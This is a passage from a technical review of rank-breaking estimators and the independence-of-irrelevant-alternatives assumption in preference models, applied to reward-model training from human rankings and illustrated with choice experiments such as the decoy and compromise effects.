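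Rank-breaking saves the most computation when a rater names only the item in position p and the unordered group above it, because it replaces a sum over (p − 1)! possible orders with k − p comparisons. Khetan and Oh show that, in this case, the bound on the squared error is about p times the lower limit for unbiased estimators, ignoring logarithmic factors. For p = 10, the bound is about ten times the limit for squared error, or about three times for the error itself.

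This loss occurs because rank-breaking keeps only the choice at position 10. It discards the part of the rater's answer that shows which nine items beat all the others, which is about as informative as nine further choices. The actual loss may be smaller than a factor of p, since Khetan and Oh compare an upper bound for one method with a lower bound for others.

For top-m rankings, the full likelihood is already easy to compute, so rank-breaking has no computational advantage, though it loses almost no accuracy. In simulations with 1,024 items and choice sets of 128, Khetan and Oh found that weights of 1/(k − p) gave the same error as the full likelihood, while equal weights gave a somewhat larger error. The moment method of Azari Soufiani and colleagues had a larger error than weighted rank-breaking but ran about four times as fast.

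When all items are equally strong, the loss can be calculated exactly. The table gives the share of a full ranking's information that each method uses. A method that uses 50% needs twice as many rankings to match the accuracy of the full likelihood.

| Method | k = 4 | k = 10 | Limit for large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full breaking, weights 1/(k − p) | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Full breaking, equal weights | 94% | 87% | 75% |
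| Random pairs with no shared items | 52% | 35% | 25% |

So even equal weights cost little for sets of four.

For reward models, Zhu and colleagues prove that the full likelihood and equally weighted full breaking both converge to the right feature weights, but the full likelihood has smaller variance in large samples. They also simulated 10 to 500 rankings with three features, drawing the features and the true weights from normal distributions. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater for sets of nine items than for sets of four.

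For finite samples, however, the guarantee is weaker for the full likelihood than for full breaking, because the full likelihood's error bound contains an extra factor of k². Zhu and colleagues think this factor comes from a loose proof, and their simulations support that view.

However, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, report that the pairwise loss performed better empirically than the full-likelihood loss. Both results can be right, because the large-sample theorem doesn't cover the setting Lee and colleagues study. Zhu and colleagues compare the estimates that exactly maximize each likelihood on a fixed set of questions. Lee and colleagues make small updates after each ranking and use the current estimates to choose the next responses to show, so the two losses can lead to different questions as well as different estimates.

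### Standard errors when the comparisons overlap

The dependence between comparisons leaves the estimates consistent but makes the usual standard errors wrong. Suppose a rater ranks four equally strong items. Item A is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so it beats 3, 2, 1 or 0 of the others with probability 1/4 each. Its number of wins has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.25. Three independent fair contests would give the same mean but a variance of only 0.75.

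The averages agree, but a program that treats the comparisons as independent uses the smaller variance. The comparisons are correlated because they share an item. If A beats B, the chance that A also beats C rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

For full breaking with equal weights and equally strong items, the true variance is (k + 1)/3 times the variance the program reports. The standard errors should be 1.3 times as large for sets of four and 1.9 times as large for sets of ten. For sets of ten, a reported 95% confidence interval contains the true value only about 69% of the time.

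The weights 1/(k − p) don't solve this problem. Multiplying every weight by 100 leaves the estimates unchanged but divides the reported standard errors by ten, so the size of the standard errors is largely arbitrary. With weights of exactly 1/(k − p) and ten equally strong items, the reported standard errors are about 23% too large.

To get correct standard errors, the analyst has to treat each ranking as one observation. The large-sample variance that Zhu and colleagues derive for the split-into-pairs estimator does this. It has the form

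H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n,

where H is the average curvature of the pairwise log-likelihood for one ranking, and J is the variance of its gradient from one ranking to the next. If the comparisons were independent and equally weighted, J would equal H and the formula would reduce to the usual H⁻¹/n. Another option is to resample whole rankings with replacement, refit the model each time and measure how much the estimates vary. An analyst who keeps only pairs with no shared items can use ordinary standard errors, since those comparisons really are independent under Plackett–Luce, but she pays for this with the lost information in the table above.

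### Simulations with small samples and real rankings

An inconsistent estimator can have a smaller error than a consistent one when data are scarce. Khetan and Oh simulated 1,024 items with utilities spread evenly between −2 and 2. Each rater saw 128 random items and revealed which items were in eight randomly chosen positions of their ranking. One estimator used the separators with weights of 1/(k − p). The other gave equal weight to the same number of comparisons, picked at random from those the answers implied.

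With many rankings, the separator-based estimator had the lower mean squared error, which kept falling in proportion to 1/n. With few rankings, the inconsistent estimator was more accurate because its estimates varied less. Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, and only the variance shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose one estimator has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 4/n, while another has no bias and a variance of 10/n. The biased estimator has the smaller error until n reaches 600. An analyst with little data may therefore get better estimates by keeping some comparisons that make the estimator inconsistent, though she would need simulations to find how many rankings it takes for the consistent estimator to become more accurate.

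Errors can also differ greatly between items in ways that an average doesn't show. When Khetan and Oh's simulated raters listed their top 16 out of 128, the errors were much larger for weak items than for strong ones, because weak items rarely made the list. When the 16 revealed positions were spread at random over the ranking, the errors were about the same for all items. When raters listed only their worst eight, only the weakest 400 or so items had good estimates, and about 200 of the strongest never appeared in a usable comparison. More rankings barely reduced the overall error.

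Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested their moment method on synthetic rankings and on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They reported that it ran much faster than a standard algorithm for the full likelihood, with competitive accuracy. Khetan and Oh followed the same procedure on the sushi data. Because the true strengths are unknown for real rankings, they fitted Plackett–Luce to all 5,000 rankings, treated the result as the truth, and tried to recover it from top-m lists. Weighted rank-breaking had a smaller squared error than the moment method, and also did better on rankings of 100 jokes and on 5,738 ballots from a five-candidate election.

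Such a test measures how quickly a method approaches the Plackett–Luce fit for the whole dataset. It would give similar results even if the model described people poorly, and there are signs that it describes sushi preferences poorly. Khetan and Oh measured how well each method's overall order agreed with the individual rankings, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With all 5,000 full rankings, the full likelihood and weighted rank-breaking both scored 0.309. The Borda count, which adds up the positions without a model of choice, scored 0.315.

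A correlation of 0.309 means that the overall order agrees with a typical person's order on about 65% of pairs. Plackett–Luce allows people to disagree, so this is not itself evidence against the model. But with 5,000 top-two lists, the correlation fell to 0.199 for both the full likelihood and weighted rank-breaking. If the model were correct, that many lists should put the ten items in nearly the same order as the full rankings do, and the correlation should hardly change. So if Khetan and Oh measured agreement with the full rankings in both cases, one set of strengths can't predict both which sushi people like best and how they order the rest.

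### What larger choice sets add

The benefit of showing each rater more than two items depends on what the rater reports. When the items are equally strong, choosing one favourite from k items gives 1 − 1/k units of information, so a choice from two gives 0.5 units, a choice from four gives 0.75, and a choice from ten gives 0.9. The total stays below 1 for any k, so naming a favourite always gives less information than two pairwise comparisons on this measure. The error still falls in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for pairs.

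Each further position the rater fills in adds another choice, and so almost another unit. A top-three ranking of ten items carries 2.7 units. A full ranking carries 7.1, equivalent to 14 independent pairwise comparisons, which is far fewer than the 45 comparisons that full breaking extracts. These figures follow from the lower bounds of Hajek and colleagues and of Khetan and Oh.

The simulation with 81,920 raters who named favourites fits this account. When Khetan and Oh increased those raters' choice sets from 2 items to 128, with weights of 1/(k − p), the error hardly changed.

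When strengths differ, favourites also provide more information about strong items than about weak ones. For the same four answers A, B, C and D, with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, the next table gives the approximate number of raters needed to estimate a difference in utility with a standard error of 0.1, using the full likelihood. In the first row, each rater sees one of the six pairs at random.

| What each rater reports | A against B | C against D |
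|---|---|---|
| One random pair | 1,340 | 1,430 |
| Favourite of four | 580 | 1,500 |
| Top two of four | 360 | 660 |
| Full ranking of four | 310 | 380 |

Asking raters for their favourite of four answers gives more than twice as much information about how the two best compare as asking them to judge a random pair, but slightly less about how the two worst, C and D, compare. Also asking for a second choice more than halves the number of raters needed to compare C and D.

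*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) proves a more general result about weak items. Every rater sees the whole pool and reports either a full ranking or a favourite, and the analyst wants an overall order that is wrong only for pairs whose utilities differ by less than ε. The noise in the raters' utilities can follow any distribution in a broad family that includes the Gumbel and the normal.

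With full rankings, the number of answers needed is proportional to V/ε², where V is the variance of the noise. With only favourites, it is proportional to V/(P_min × ε²), where P_min is the probability that the least popular item wins. Alovisetti and colleagues give algorithms that achieve these rates, apart from logarithmic factors, and prove that no algorithm can improve on them in the worst case. With k items, P_min can't exceed 1/k, so ranking ten items from favourites alone takes at least ten times as many answers by this measure, and far more if one item almost never wins.

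An earlier analysis by Saha and Gopalan gave a more favourable rate for winner-only answers, with no dependence on P_min. Alovisetti and colleagues attribute the difference to the error measure, because Saha and Gopalan measured errors as differences in strength. Two items with strengths 0.02 and 0.01 differ by only 0.01 in strength but by 0.69 in utility, so confusing them is a trivial mistake when measured in strength and a serious one when measured in utility. Such mistakes matter if an analyst needs scores for bad items too, but not if the aim is only to find the best items.

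Larger sets also help when raters rank everything they see. Hajek and colleagues simulated full rankings of 1,024 items and split each one into random groups of between 2 and 512 items, so each item appeared equally often whatever the group size. The mean squared error was about four times as high with pairs as with groups of 512 when all the items were equally strong, and about six times as high when the utilities ranged from −2 to 2. A smaller simulation in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared types of answer on a driving task and a lunar-landing game, with 25 questions each. Ranking three options trained the reward function as well as choosing a favourite from five.

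For reward models, theory was slower to show a benefit. The guarantees that Zhu and colleagues and others had proved for the full likelihood got worse as the choice sets grew, although a longer ranking contains more information. Lee and colleagues removed this anomaly. Their algorithm chooses which responses to show, favouring those whose relative rewards are most uncertain, and receives a full ranking of them. The final policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. Its average shortfall in true reward, compared with always picking the best response, is at most proportional to

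q/√(nk),

ignoring logarithms, where q is the number of features and every set has k responses. By this guarantee, ranking eight responses instead of two halves the shortfall for the same number of rankings. Lee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a constant times q/(k√n). The two limits differ by a factor of √k, so it's still unknown whether the benefit of larger sets could be greater than their algorithm achieves.

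In all these results, a rater who ranks ten items is assumed to follow the same model, with the same amount of noise, as one who compares two. This is doubtful for large sets because human attention is limited. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues analyze only small sets, and they cite a recommendation to ask people about no more than seven options at a time.

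## What independence of irrelevant alternatives permits, and what goes wrong without it

Under IIA, the odds of choosing one item over another are the same in every choice set that contains both. An analyst can therefore apply evidence from one set to all the others, and draw conclusions about comparisons that no rater made. When the odds depend on the set, this method can misestimate the items' strengths and sometimes rank them in the wrong order.

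### Inferences that rely on IIA

Suppose a rater picks A from a set of four answers, A, B, C and D, with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1. The analyst records that A beat B, although nobody asked the rater to compare those two alone. To see why this works, consider only the raters who pick A or B. A's share among them is

P(A | S) / (P(A | S) + P(B | S)) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3) = 4/7,

which is also the share who would pick A if they saw only A and B. IIA makes the two shares equal for any pair and any set, so the analyst can ignore the raters who picked C or D when she compares A with B.

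In any random utility model, each recorded comparison is true because the winner had the highest noisy utility in the set. But the recorded comparisons between A and B can be unrepresentative, because they leave out the raters who picked C or D. Without IIA, those raters' preferences between A and B may differ from those of the raters who picked A or B.

The analyst can also pool answers from different sets. In every set that contains both i and j, their expected wins are in the ratio w_i to w_j, so their totals across those sets are too. For example, if 1,000 raters see all four answers and 700 see only A and B, A should win 400 times in each group and B 300 times. The pooled odds are 800 to 600, still 4 to 3. Position-p breaking works for the same reason, even though the remaining items differ between rankings.

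Pooling also works for items that never appear together, as long as each appears with the same reference item b, because w_i / w_j = (w_i / w_b) / (w_j / w_b). Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, use this to rank a large number of items. They divide the items into sets that all include the reference item, estimate every other item's strength relative to it, and sort. With 1,000 items, the analyst needs 999 ratios instead of an estimate for each of 499,500 pairs.

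One of their algorithms estimates the ratio by counting how often item i wins between consecutive wins for the reference item b. It ignores rounds that other items win. Item i wins each remaining round with probability w_i / (w_i + w_b), so the average count is w_i / w_b, whatever else is in the set. For example, an item three times as strong as b wins an average of three times between wins for b.

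Analysts often want to choose the next set in light of earlier answers, so as to spend questions on items whose order is still in doubt. This could bias the estimates, but a lemma by Saha and Gopalan shows that under the Plackett–Luce model it doesn't. Suppose every set contains both i and j, and one of the two wins N times. The probability that N is at least v, and that i's share of those wins exceeds w_i / (w_i + w_j) by η or more, is at most

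exp(−2vη²).

The same limit applies to the probability that the share is too low by η or more. With at least 1,000 relevant wins, the probability of an error of five percentage points or more in a given direction is below 0.7%.

The proof replaces the rater with coins. Imagine a row of coins, tossed in advance and covered, each with probability w_i / (w_i + w_j) of showing "i". In each round, a separate random draw decides whether the winner is one of the pair, which happens with probability (w_i + w_j) / W_S, where W_S is the sum of the strengths in the set. If it is, uncovering the next coin determines which of the two won. By IIA this procedure gives every item its correct chance of winning. The analyst's choice of set affects how soon she uncovers the next coin but not what it shows. The limit is then Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent tosses. (The lemma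 as stated lets each set depend on the earlier sets. It also holds if the sets depend on earlier winners, though the last step then needs a version of the inequality that covers all values of N from v upwards at once.)

Saha and Gaillard (2024), in *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Don't Repeat the Moves*, apply the idea to a shop that shows each customer a few products and learns what sells. Buying nothing counts as an item in every set and serves as the reference. After each customer, the algorithm updates the pairwise win counts, sets each product's strength to the top of its confidence interval, and offers the set that looks best under those strengths. Pooling the counts avoids the need, in some earlier methods, to show the same products repeatedly until a customer buys nothing.

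The shop also needs to predict choices from sets that no customer has seen. If product i brings in r_i, the expected revenue from offering S is

sum over i in S of r_i × w_i / (w_0 + W_S),

where w_0 is the strength of buying nothing. The algorithm can calculate this for any set once it has the strengths. Without IIA there would be far more to learn. Ten items form 1,013 sets of two or more, and it takes 4,097 numbers to describe the choice probabilities in all of them if nothing links one set to another. Under IIA it takes nine.

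Finally, IIA helps to justify treating each lower rank as a new choice among the remaining items. If a rater puts A first, she chooses her second from B, C and D, and IIA implies that the odds among those three are the same as when A was available. Treating ranks this way also requires Han and Xu's second condition, that successive choices are independent. Saha and Gopalan prove that, under both conditions, asking for top-m rankings instead of favourites cuts the number of questions needed to rank a pool by a factor of m.

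### Near-duplicates

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give a simple case in which IIA is implausible. Three messages guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half the votes when they are the only options. Under IIA, their shares must stay equal when "feline" is added, and since "feline" is as good a guess as "cat", each message must get a third. But "feline" means the same as "cat", and offering it shouldn't make anybody like dogs less. More plausibly, "dog" keeps its half while "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each, so the odds of "dog" against "cat" rise from 1 to 2.

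The multinomial logit model goes wrong here because it draws independent noise for every item. "Feline" gets its own draw, which gives the cat side a second chance to win. But somebody who likes one of the two messages likes the other just as much, so the two utilities rise and fall together. Yellott's trays of drinks don't have this problem because every drink has the same number of copies.

The near-duplicate undermines each of the inferences above. Suppose 100 people see "dog" and "cat" and another 100 see all three messages. "Dog" wins 50 times in each group, while "cat" wins 50 times in the first and 25 in the second. The pooled odds of "dog" over "cat" are 4 to 3, though they are 1 to 1 in the first group and 2 to 1 in the second. An analyst who adds "feline" to more of the sets can push the pooled odds up towards 2 to 1, and one who chooses sets adaptively might do so without noticing.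 Lower ranks also can't be treated as fresh choices among the remaining messages. A cat lover who ranks "cat" first always ranks "feline" second, but when people choose between only "dog" and "feline", half pick "dog".

Xu and colleagues conclude that human preferences for text violate IIA, because almost any message has others that are virtually equivalent. That seems right in principle, but the size of the error depends on how often near-duplicates appear in the same choice set, which can't be inferred from the argument alone. They also note that the flaw is not pronounced under the most common approach, in which developers fit a reward model to pairwise comparisons and then adjust the language model to maximise reward.

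### One rater and a population

IIA can hold for every rater and still fail for the population. Suppose every rater chooses by the multinomial logit model, which satisfies IIA. Half have strengths 8, 1 and 1 for "dog", "cat" and "feline", and the other half have strengths 1, 8 and 8. When only "dog" and "cat" are available, the population splits evenly. When all three messages are available, "dog" is chosen (8/10 + 1/17)/2 = 43% of the time and "cat" (1/10 + 8/17)/2 = 29%. Adding "feline" raises the odds of "dog" over "cat" from 1 to 1.5 because most of the raters who choose "feline" would otherwise have chosen "cat".

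Conversely, a population's choices can satisfy IIA even when each person has fixed tastes and never wavers, as in McFadden's second interpretation of the noise. Testing IIA by asking one person the same questions many times can therefore give a different result from asking many people once.

A single rater can also violate IIA. Someone undecided between dogs and cats might choose "dog" half the time, with or without "feline" on the list. Fitting one strength per item to everybody's answers requires IIA to hold for the population, which is harder to satisfy when groups of raters want different things.

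### Three estimates from one population

The consequences can be serious even with three responses, y1, y2 and y3. Suppose all raters like y1 and y2 equally and order them at random, but 60% prefer both to y3, while the other 40% put y3 first. If raters compare only y1 and y3, 60% pick y1.

If raters see all three responses and name a favourite, y1 and y2 get 30% each and y3 gets 40%. The multinomial logit model fits these shares exactly, and the strength of y3 relative to y1 is 0.4/0.3 = 4/3. Breaking each answer into pairs won by the favourite gives the same ratio, because y3 beats y1 in 40% of answers and y1 beats y3 in 30%. Both methods rate y3 the strongest, although it is the least popular response in pairwise votes. The 30% of raters who picked y2 also prefer y1 to y3, but their answers don't record that preference.

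Full rankings do show it:

| Ranking | y1, y2, y3 | y2, y1, y3 | y3, y1, y2 | y3, y2, y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

Here y3 is above y1 in 40% of rankings and below it in 60%, so full breaking gives a ratio of 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

Fitting the Plackett–Luce likelihood to the same rankings gives a third answer. Since y1 and y2 are interchangeable, set both their strengths to 1 and call the strength of y3 r. Apart from a constant, the average log-likelihood is

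0.4 ln r − ln(2 + r) − 0.6 ln(1 + r).

The middle term comes from everybody's first choice among three responses. The last comes from the 60% whose second choice is between y3 and whichever of y1 and y2 they haven't yet picked. Setting the derivative to zero gives

0.4/r = 1/(2 + r) + 0.6/(1 + r),

which simplifies to 6r² + 5r − 4 = 0. The only positive solution is r = 1/2.

The likelihood treats each second place as a new choice governed by the same strengths as the first. The first choices alone would give a ratio of 4/3, while the second choices alone would give zero because y3 loses every time it is still available for second place. The estimate of 1/2 is a compromise between these two incompatible sets of choices.

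The next table compares the fits with the raters' behaviour. It includes full breaking with Khetan and Oh's weights of 1/(k − p), under which each second-place comparison counts twice as much as each first-place one.

| Data and method | Strength of y3 relative to y1 | Predicted share preferring y3 to y1 | Predicted share picking y3 from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual behaviour | – | 40% | 40% |
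| Favourites, broken into pairs or not | 4/3 | 57% | 40% |
| Full rankings, full breaking with equal weights | 2/3 | 40% | 25% |
| Full rankings, Plackett–Luce likelihood | 1/2 | 33% | 20% |
| Full rankings, full breaking with weights 1/(k − p) | 4/9 | 31% | 18% |

Only full breaking with equal weights matches the pairwise preference rate of 60:40, but it badly underpredicts how often y3 wins from the full set. No single strength for y3 could match both rates. Here, the weights that reduce error when Plackett–Luce is correct give the estimate furthest below 2/3.

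The share of raters who must put y3 first for it to come out on top also depends on the method: more than a third with favourites, half with equally weighted full breaking, 56% with the Plackett–Luce likelihood, and 60% with weights of 1/(k − p). Near-duplicates therefore hurt each other when raters name favourites but can help each other when raters give full rankings. If the first group had three near-duplicates instead of two, y3 would need only a quarter of the favourites. Xu and colleagues trained reward models that reversed a majority's preference in this way.

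Neither more raters nor a better rank-breaking method can correct the winner-only estimate. Consider a second population that follows Plackett–Luce exactly, with strengths 3, 3 and 4. Its members also pick the three responses as favourites 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, but 57% of them do prefer y3 to y1. The two populations produce identical winner-only data even though their majorities disagree about y1 and y3. To tell them apart, the analyst must ask raters for more than their favourite or show them different sets of responses.

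### Why full rankings preserve pairwise preference rates

In a random utility model, a rater ranks i above j exactly when u_i is greater than u_j, and she would pick i under the same condition if she saw only those two. The share of full rankings that place i above j therefore equals the share of raters who would pick i from the pair. This holds for any noise distribution, even if the noise is correlated across items, as it is for "cat" and "feline".

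Favourites don't have this property, because the analyst learns whether a rater prefers i to j only when one of them is that rater's favourite, and those raters may not be typical.

The argument assumes that the utilities don't depend on which options are shown. Suppose raters compare two answers to an arithmetic problem, one fluent but wrong and the other terse but right, and 60% prefer the fluent one. If they also saw a third answer that agreed with the terse one, some might check the arithmetic, and only 30% might then rank the fluent answer above the terse one. Full breaking would then give an estimate of 30%, which is correct when all three answers are shown but too low when raters see only the original two. In some laboratory experiments, adding an option has changed people's preference between the original two.

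### Arrow's condition for voting rules

The fitted strengths can disagree with the pairwise preference rates even when those rates are preserved. They agreed in the example above because y1 and y2 were interchangeable. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which they don't. Five people rank colours. Two prefer red to blue and three prefer blue to red. When green becomes available, the first two rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

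Nobody's preference between red and blue has changed, so blue still beats red by three votes to two. But after full breaking, red has seven pairwise wins, blue has six and green has two. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the items by total wins, because at the maximum of the likelihood each item's predicted wins equal its observed wins, and a stronger item has more predicted wins. The fitted strengths are about 4.7 for red, 3.5 for blue and 1 for green. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but 60% actually prefer blue.

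Ordering options by their total pairwise wins is equivalent to the Borda count. The Borda count violates a different condition, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, that the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced around 1950. For rules that combine individual rankings into a group decision, Arrow's condition requires the group's choice between two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Under the Borda count, blue would have won by eight to seven if the two people who prefer red had placed green last, so their ranking of green determines whether red or blue wins.

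Luce's condition is a claim about how people choose, so researchers can test whether it holds for a given population. Arrow's condition is a requirement on a rule for producing a group ranking, and the rule must meet it whatever the voters prefer. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no such rule can meet this condition together with a few mild requirements, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not making one voter a dictator.

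The colour example also shows that the two conditions differ. No one ranks green first, so adding it leaves the odds of red against blue at 2 to 3 among first choices, as Luce's condition requires for that pair, but it still reverses their order under the Borda count. A model fitted to first choices would have put blue above red, as the majority does, so full rankings don't always give the better order.

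Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues to argue that standard reward-model training behaves like the Borda count. They propose replacing it with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that always picks the option that beats every other by majority, if one exists, and may otherwise choose at random among several options. In this example it picks blue.

### Rank-breaking with other kinds of noise

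If the noise is independent across items but isn't Gumbel, IIA fails in a milder way. Suppose ten items have normal noise with standard deviation 1, and nine have equal utility while the tenth's is one unit higher. The odds that raters pick the tenth item over any one of the others are 3.2 when they see only those two, but 4.7 when they see all ten. The odds rise because an item needs an unusually high draw to beat nine competitors, and with normal noise the stronger item's advantage grows as the draw gets higher.

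Full breaking still works, because full rankings preserve the pairwise rates. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved in 2014 that it is the only consistent unweighted breaking if every item's noise is symmetric around its mean and can take any value. This holds even if the noise distributions differ between items.

For three items with identically distributed noise, the proof is short. Reversing every ranking in a symmetric model gives the same kind of model with the signs of the utilities reversed. So if comparing only first place with second is consistent, comparing only second with third must be too. The union of the two would then also be consistent. Removing that union from full breaking leaves only the comparison of first place with third, which would have to be consistent as well. But Azari Soufiani and colleagues show that comparing only first place with third is never consistent. Similar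 steps rule out the other partial breakings.

For skewed noise, the valid comparisons depend on the direction of the skew. With Gumbel noise, an analyst may use the comparisons between a position and all those below it. If the distribution is flipped so that its long tail is on the left, the analyst must use the comparisons between a position and all those above it. The flipped model describes the rater mentioned earlier who ranks from the bottom. If three items have strengths 3, 2 and 1 and this rater names only a favourite, the estimated odds of the strongest against the weakest are 4.1 instead of 3.

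With normal noise the analyst shouldn't convert the pairwise counts to strengths with the Bradley–Terry formula, although the difference is usually small. Zhao and Xia use the model's own pairwise probability, which for noise of standard deviation 1 is

P(i over j) = Φ((θ_i − θ_j)/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They choose the utilities that maximise the weighted sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Statisticians call this a composite marginal likelihood, because it combines the probabilities of parts of the data as if the parts were independent. The full likelihood of a ranking has no closed formula under normal noise, so rank-breaking saves a lot of computation even with complete rankings.

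Zhao and Xia also extend the 2014 result to weighted comparisons. For normal noise, and for other symmetric distributions whose tails fall off fast enough, the estimator is consistent only if every pair of positions has the same weight. Weights such as 1/(k − p), which give a consistent estimator under Plackett–Luce, therefore give an inconsistent one here. In simulations with ten items and normal noise, their equally weighted method was faster and more accurate than the 2014 moment method.

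An analyst may not know the noise distribution at all. Alovisetti and colleagues assume only that the noise is independent and identically distributed, that the logarithm of its density is concave, and that its variance is at most some known V. With full rankings, their algorithm breaks each one into all its pairs and estimates the pairwise preference rates directly. If item i has a utility at least ε higher than item j, the share of raters who prefer i is at least

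1/2 + (1/2) × min(2/3, ε/√(6V)).

For example, if V = 1 and ε = 0.5, at least 60% of raters prefer i. The analyst can therefore recover the order by finding which rates are clearly above one half, without estimating utilities.

Under these assumptions, the analyst can also recover the right order from favourites, because the item with the higher utility always has the higher chance of winning. However, the analyst loses the exact link between winning odds and utilities. With Gumbel noise, the difference in utility equals the scale of the noise times the logarithm of the ratio of winning probabilities. For other distributions, Alovisetti and colleagues prove only a lower bound on that ratio for a given difference in utility. They leave top-m rankings and varying subsets as open problems.

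The guarantee for favourites doesn't apply to the population that split 60:40 over y1 and y3. The winner-only fit got the order wrong there because y1 and y2 appeal to the same people, so their noise is correlated. Allowing more distributions doesn't help with near-duplicates if the model still treats each item's noise as independent.

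## Experiments and choice data on whether people satisfy the assumption

Economists and psychologists have argued about IIA since Luce proposed it. Most of their evidence comes from people choosing among consumer goods, gambles or ways to travel. The usual method is to add an option and see whether the odds of choosing one of the original options over another change. They often do, though the size and direction of the change vary a lot between studies.

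### Similar options

In his 1960 review of Luce's book, Gérard Debreu imagined a person choosing between a recording of Debussy's string quartet and one of Beethoven's eighth symphony. She picks Debussy with probability 3/5 against either of two recordings of the symphony, which have different conductors, and she has no preference between those two. The strengths are then 3 for Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven recording, so under IIA she picks Debussy from all three with probability 3/7. Adding the second Beethoven recording therefore raises her probability of choosing Beethoven from 2/5 to 4/7, which makes her more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy.

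Economists usually illustrate the problem with buses. Half the commuters in a town drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then paints half its buses red. Nobody cares about the colour, so half the commuters should still drive, with a quarter on each kind of bus. But under IIA each option gets a third, as with the near-duplicate messages about pets, so the model wrongly predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus. A planner who assumed IIA would make the same mistake when forecasting the passengers on a new line that duplicates an old one.

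Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, cite studies that found a similarity effect, in which a new option takes more than its proportional share from the options most like it. The studies found this effect for both individuals and groups.

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed an explanation he called elimination by aspects. Each option has a set of aspects, such as being cheap or needing no parking space, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect with probability proportional to its weight, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option remains. Suppose the car's own aspects and the aspects the two buses share have equal weight, while colour has almost none. About half the time the commuter picks an aspect of the car and drives. Otherwise she discards the car and chooses between the buses. Adding more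 colours of bus therefore leaves the car's share at about half. If no two options share an aspect, Tversky's rule gives the multinomial logit formula, with each option's strength equal to the total weight of its aspects.

### Inferior and extreme options

Adding the red bus changes the odds between the car and the blue bus, but it doesn't raise the share of either. A choice rule satisfies regularity if adding an option never raises the share of an existing one. Every random utility model satisfies it if the utilities don't depend on the choice set, because an item with the highest noisy utility among three also has the highest in any pair that includes it. Elimination by aspects satisfies regularity too. Experiments before 1982 seemed to support regularity. Huber and colleagues mention a 1963 study of gambles in which people's choices violated IIA but not regularity.

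Huber and colleagues looked for a violation by adding an option that few people would want. They asked 153 business students to choose between options in six categories (cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets), with each option described by two attributes. Each category had a target and a competitor, each better than the other on one attribute. The target beer was 80 cents cheaper than the competitor but 20 points lower in quality. Some students also saw a decoy that was inferior to the target but not to the competitor, such as a beer that had the same price as the target but was ten points lower in quality.

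The decoys made the targets more popular. Without a decoy, 44% of students chose a particular one of the two cars, and 66% chose it when a decoy made it the target. The effect was much smaller when 93 students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys, perhaps because many of them repeated their earlier answers. The targets' share fell from 56% to 53%. When decoys were available, students chose them only 2% of the time.

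When nobody picks the decoy, any change in the other two options' shares violates regularity, because one of them must rise. Huber and colleagues therefore predicted which share would rise. Their result, now called the attraction effect, is incompatible with every random utility model with fixed utilities, including those with correlated noise.

The Bradley–Terry model also mispredicts choices involving dominated options when people see only pairs. Suppose people split evenly between target and competitor, and 75% prefer the competitor to the decoy. The model multiplies these odds, 1 and 3, to predict odds of 3 for the target against the decoy. A quarter of people would then pick the decoy, although it's plainly worse than the target. A random utility model with correlated noise can avoid this error, because people who like the target also tend to like the decoy.

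Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure of their preferences choose the option that is easiest to justify. A decoy gives them a reason to choose the target, because the target is clearly better than the decoy. Simonson also predicted that people would favour a middle option because it is a compromise. If brands A, B, C and D are ordered from best on one attribute to best on the other, B is the middle option among A, B and C, and C is the middle option among B, C and D. Under IIA the odds of choosing B over C are the same in both sets, but Simonson's prediction implies that they are higher in the first. The results agreed with the prediction, and the effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others.

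In a well-known experiment published in 1992, Simonson and Tversky found that people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When another group could also choose an expensive camera, 22% chose the cheap one, 57% the mid-priced one and 21% the expensive one. The odds of choosing the mid-priced camera over the cheap one rose from 1 to 2.6, which clearly violates IIA. The increase in the mid-priced camera's share from 50% to 57% is less convincing evidence against regularity, because it's only about one standard error with about 110 people in each group.

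A random utility model could roughly reproduce the camera results only if most people who chose the expensive camera preferred the cheap one to the mid-priced one. Those preferences would be odd, because if tastes run along a scale from cheap to expensive, the newly added expensive camera should have taken its buyers from the mid-priced one.

| Effect | What happens when an option is added | Violates IIA | Violates every random utility model |
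|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | It takes most of its share from similar options | Yes | No |
| Attraction | An inferior option raises the share of the option it resembles | Yes | Yes |
| Compromise | The odds shift towards the option that is now in the middle | Yes | Only if that option's share rises |

### Attempts to reproduce the attraction effect

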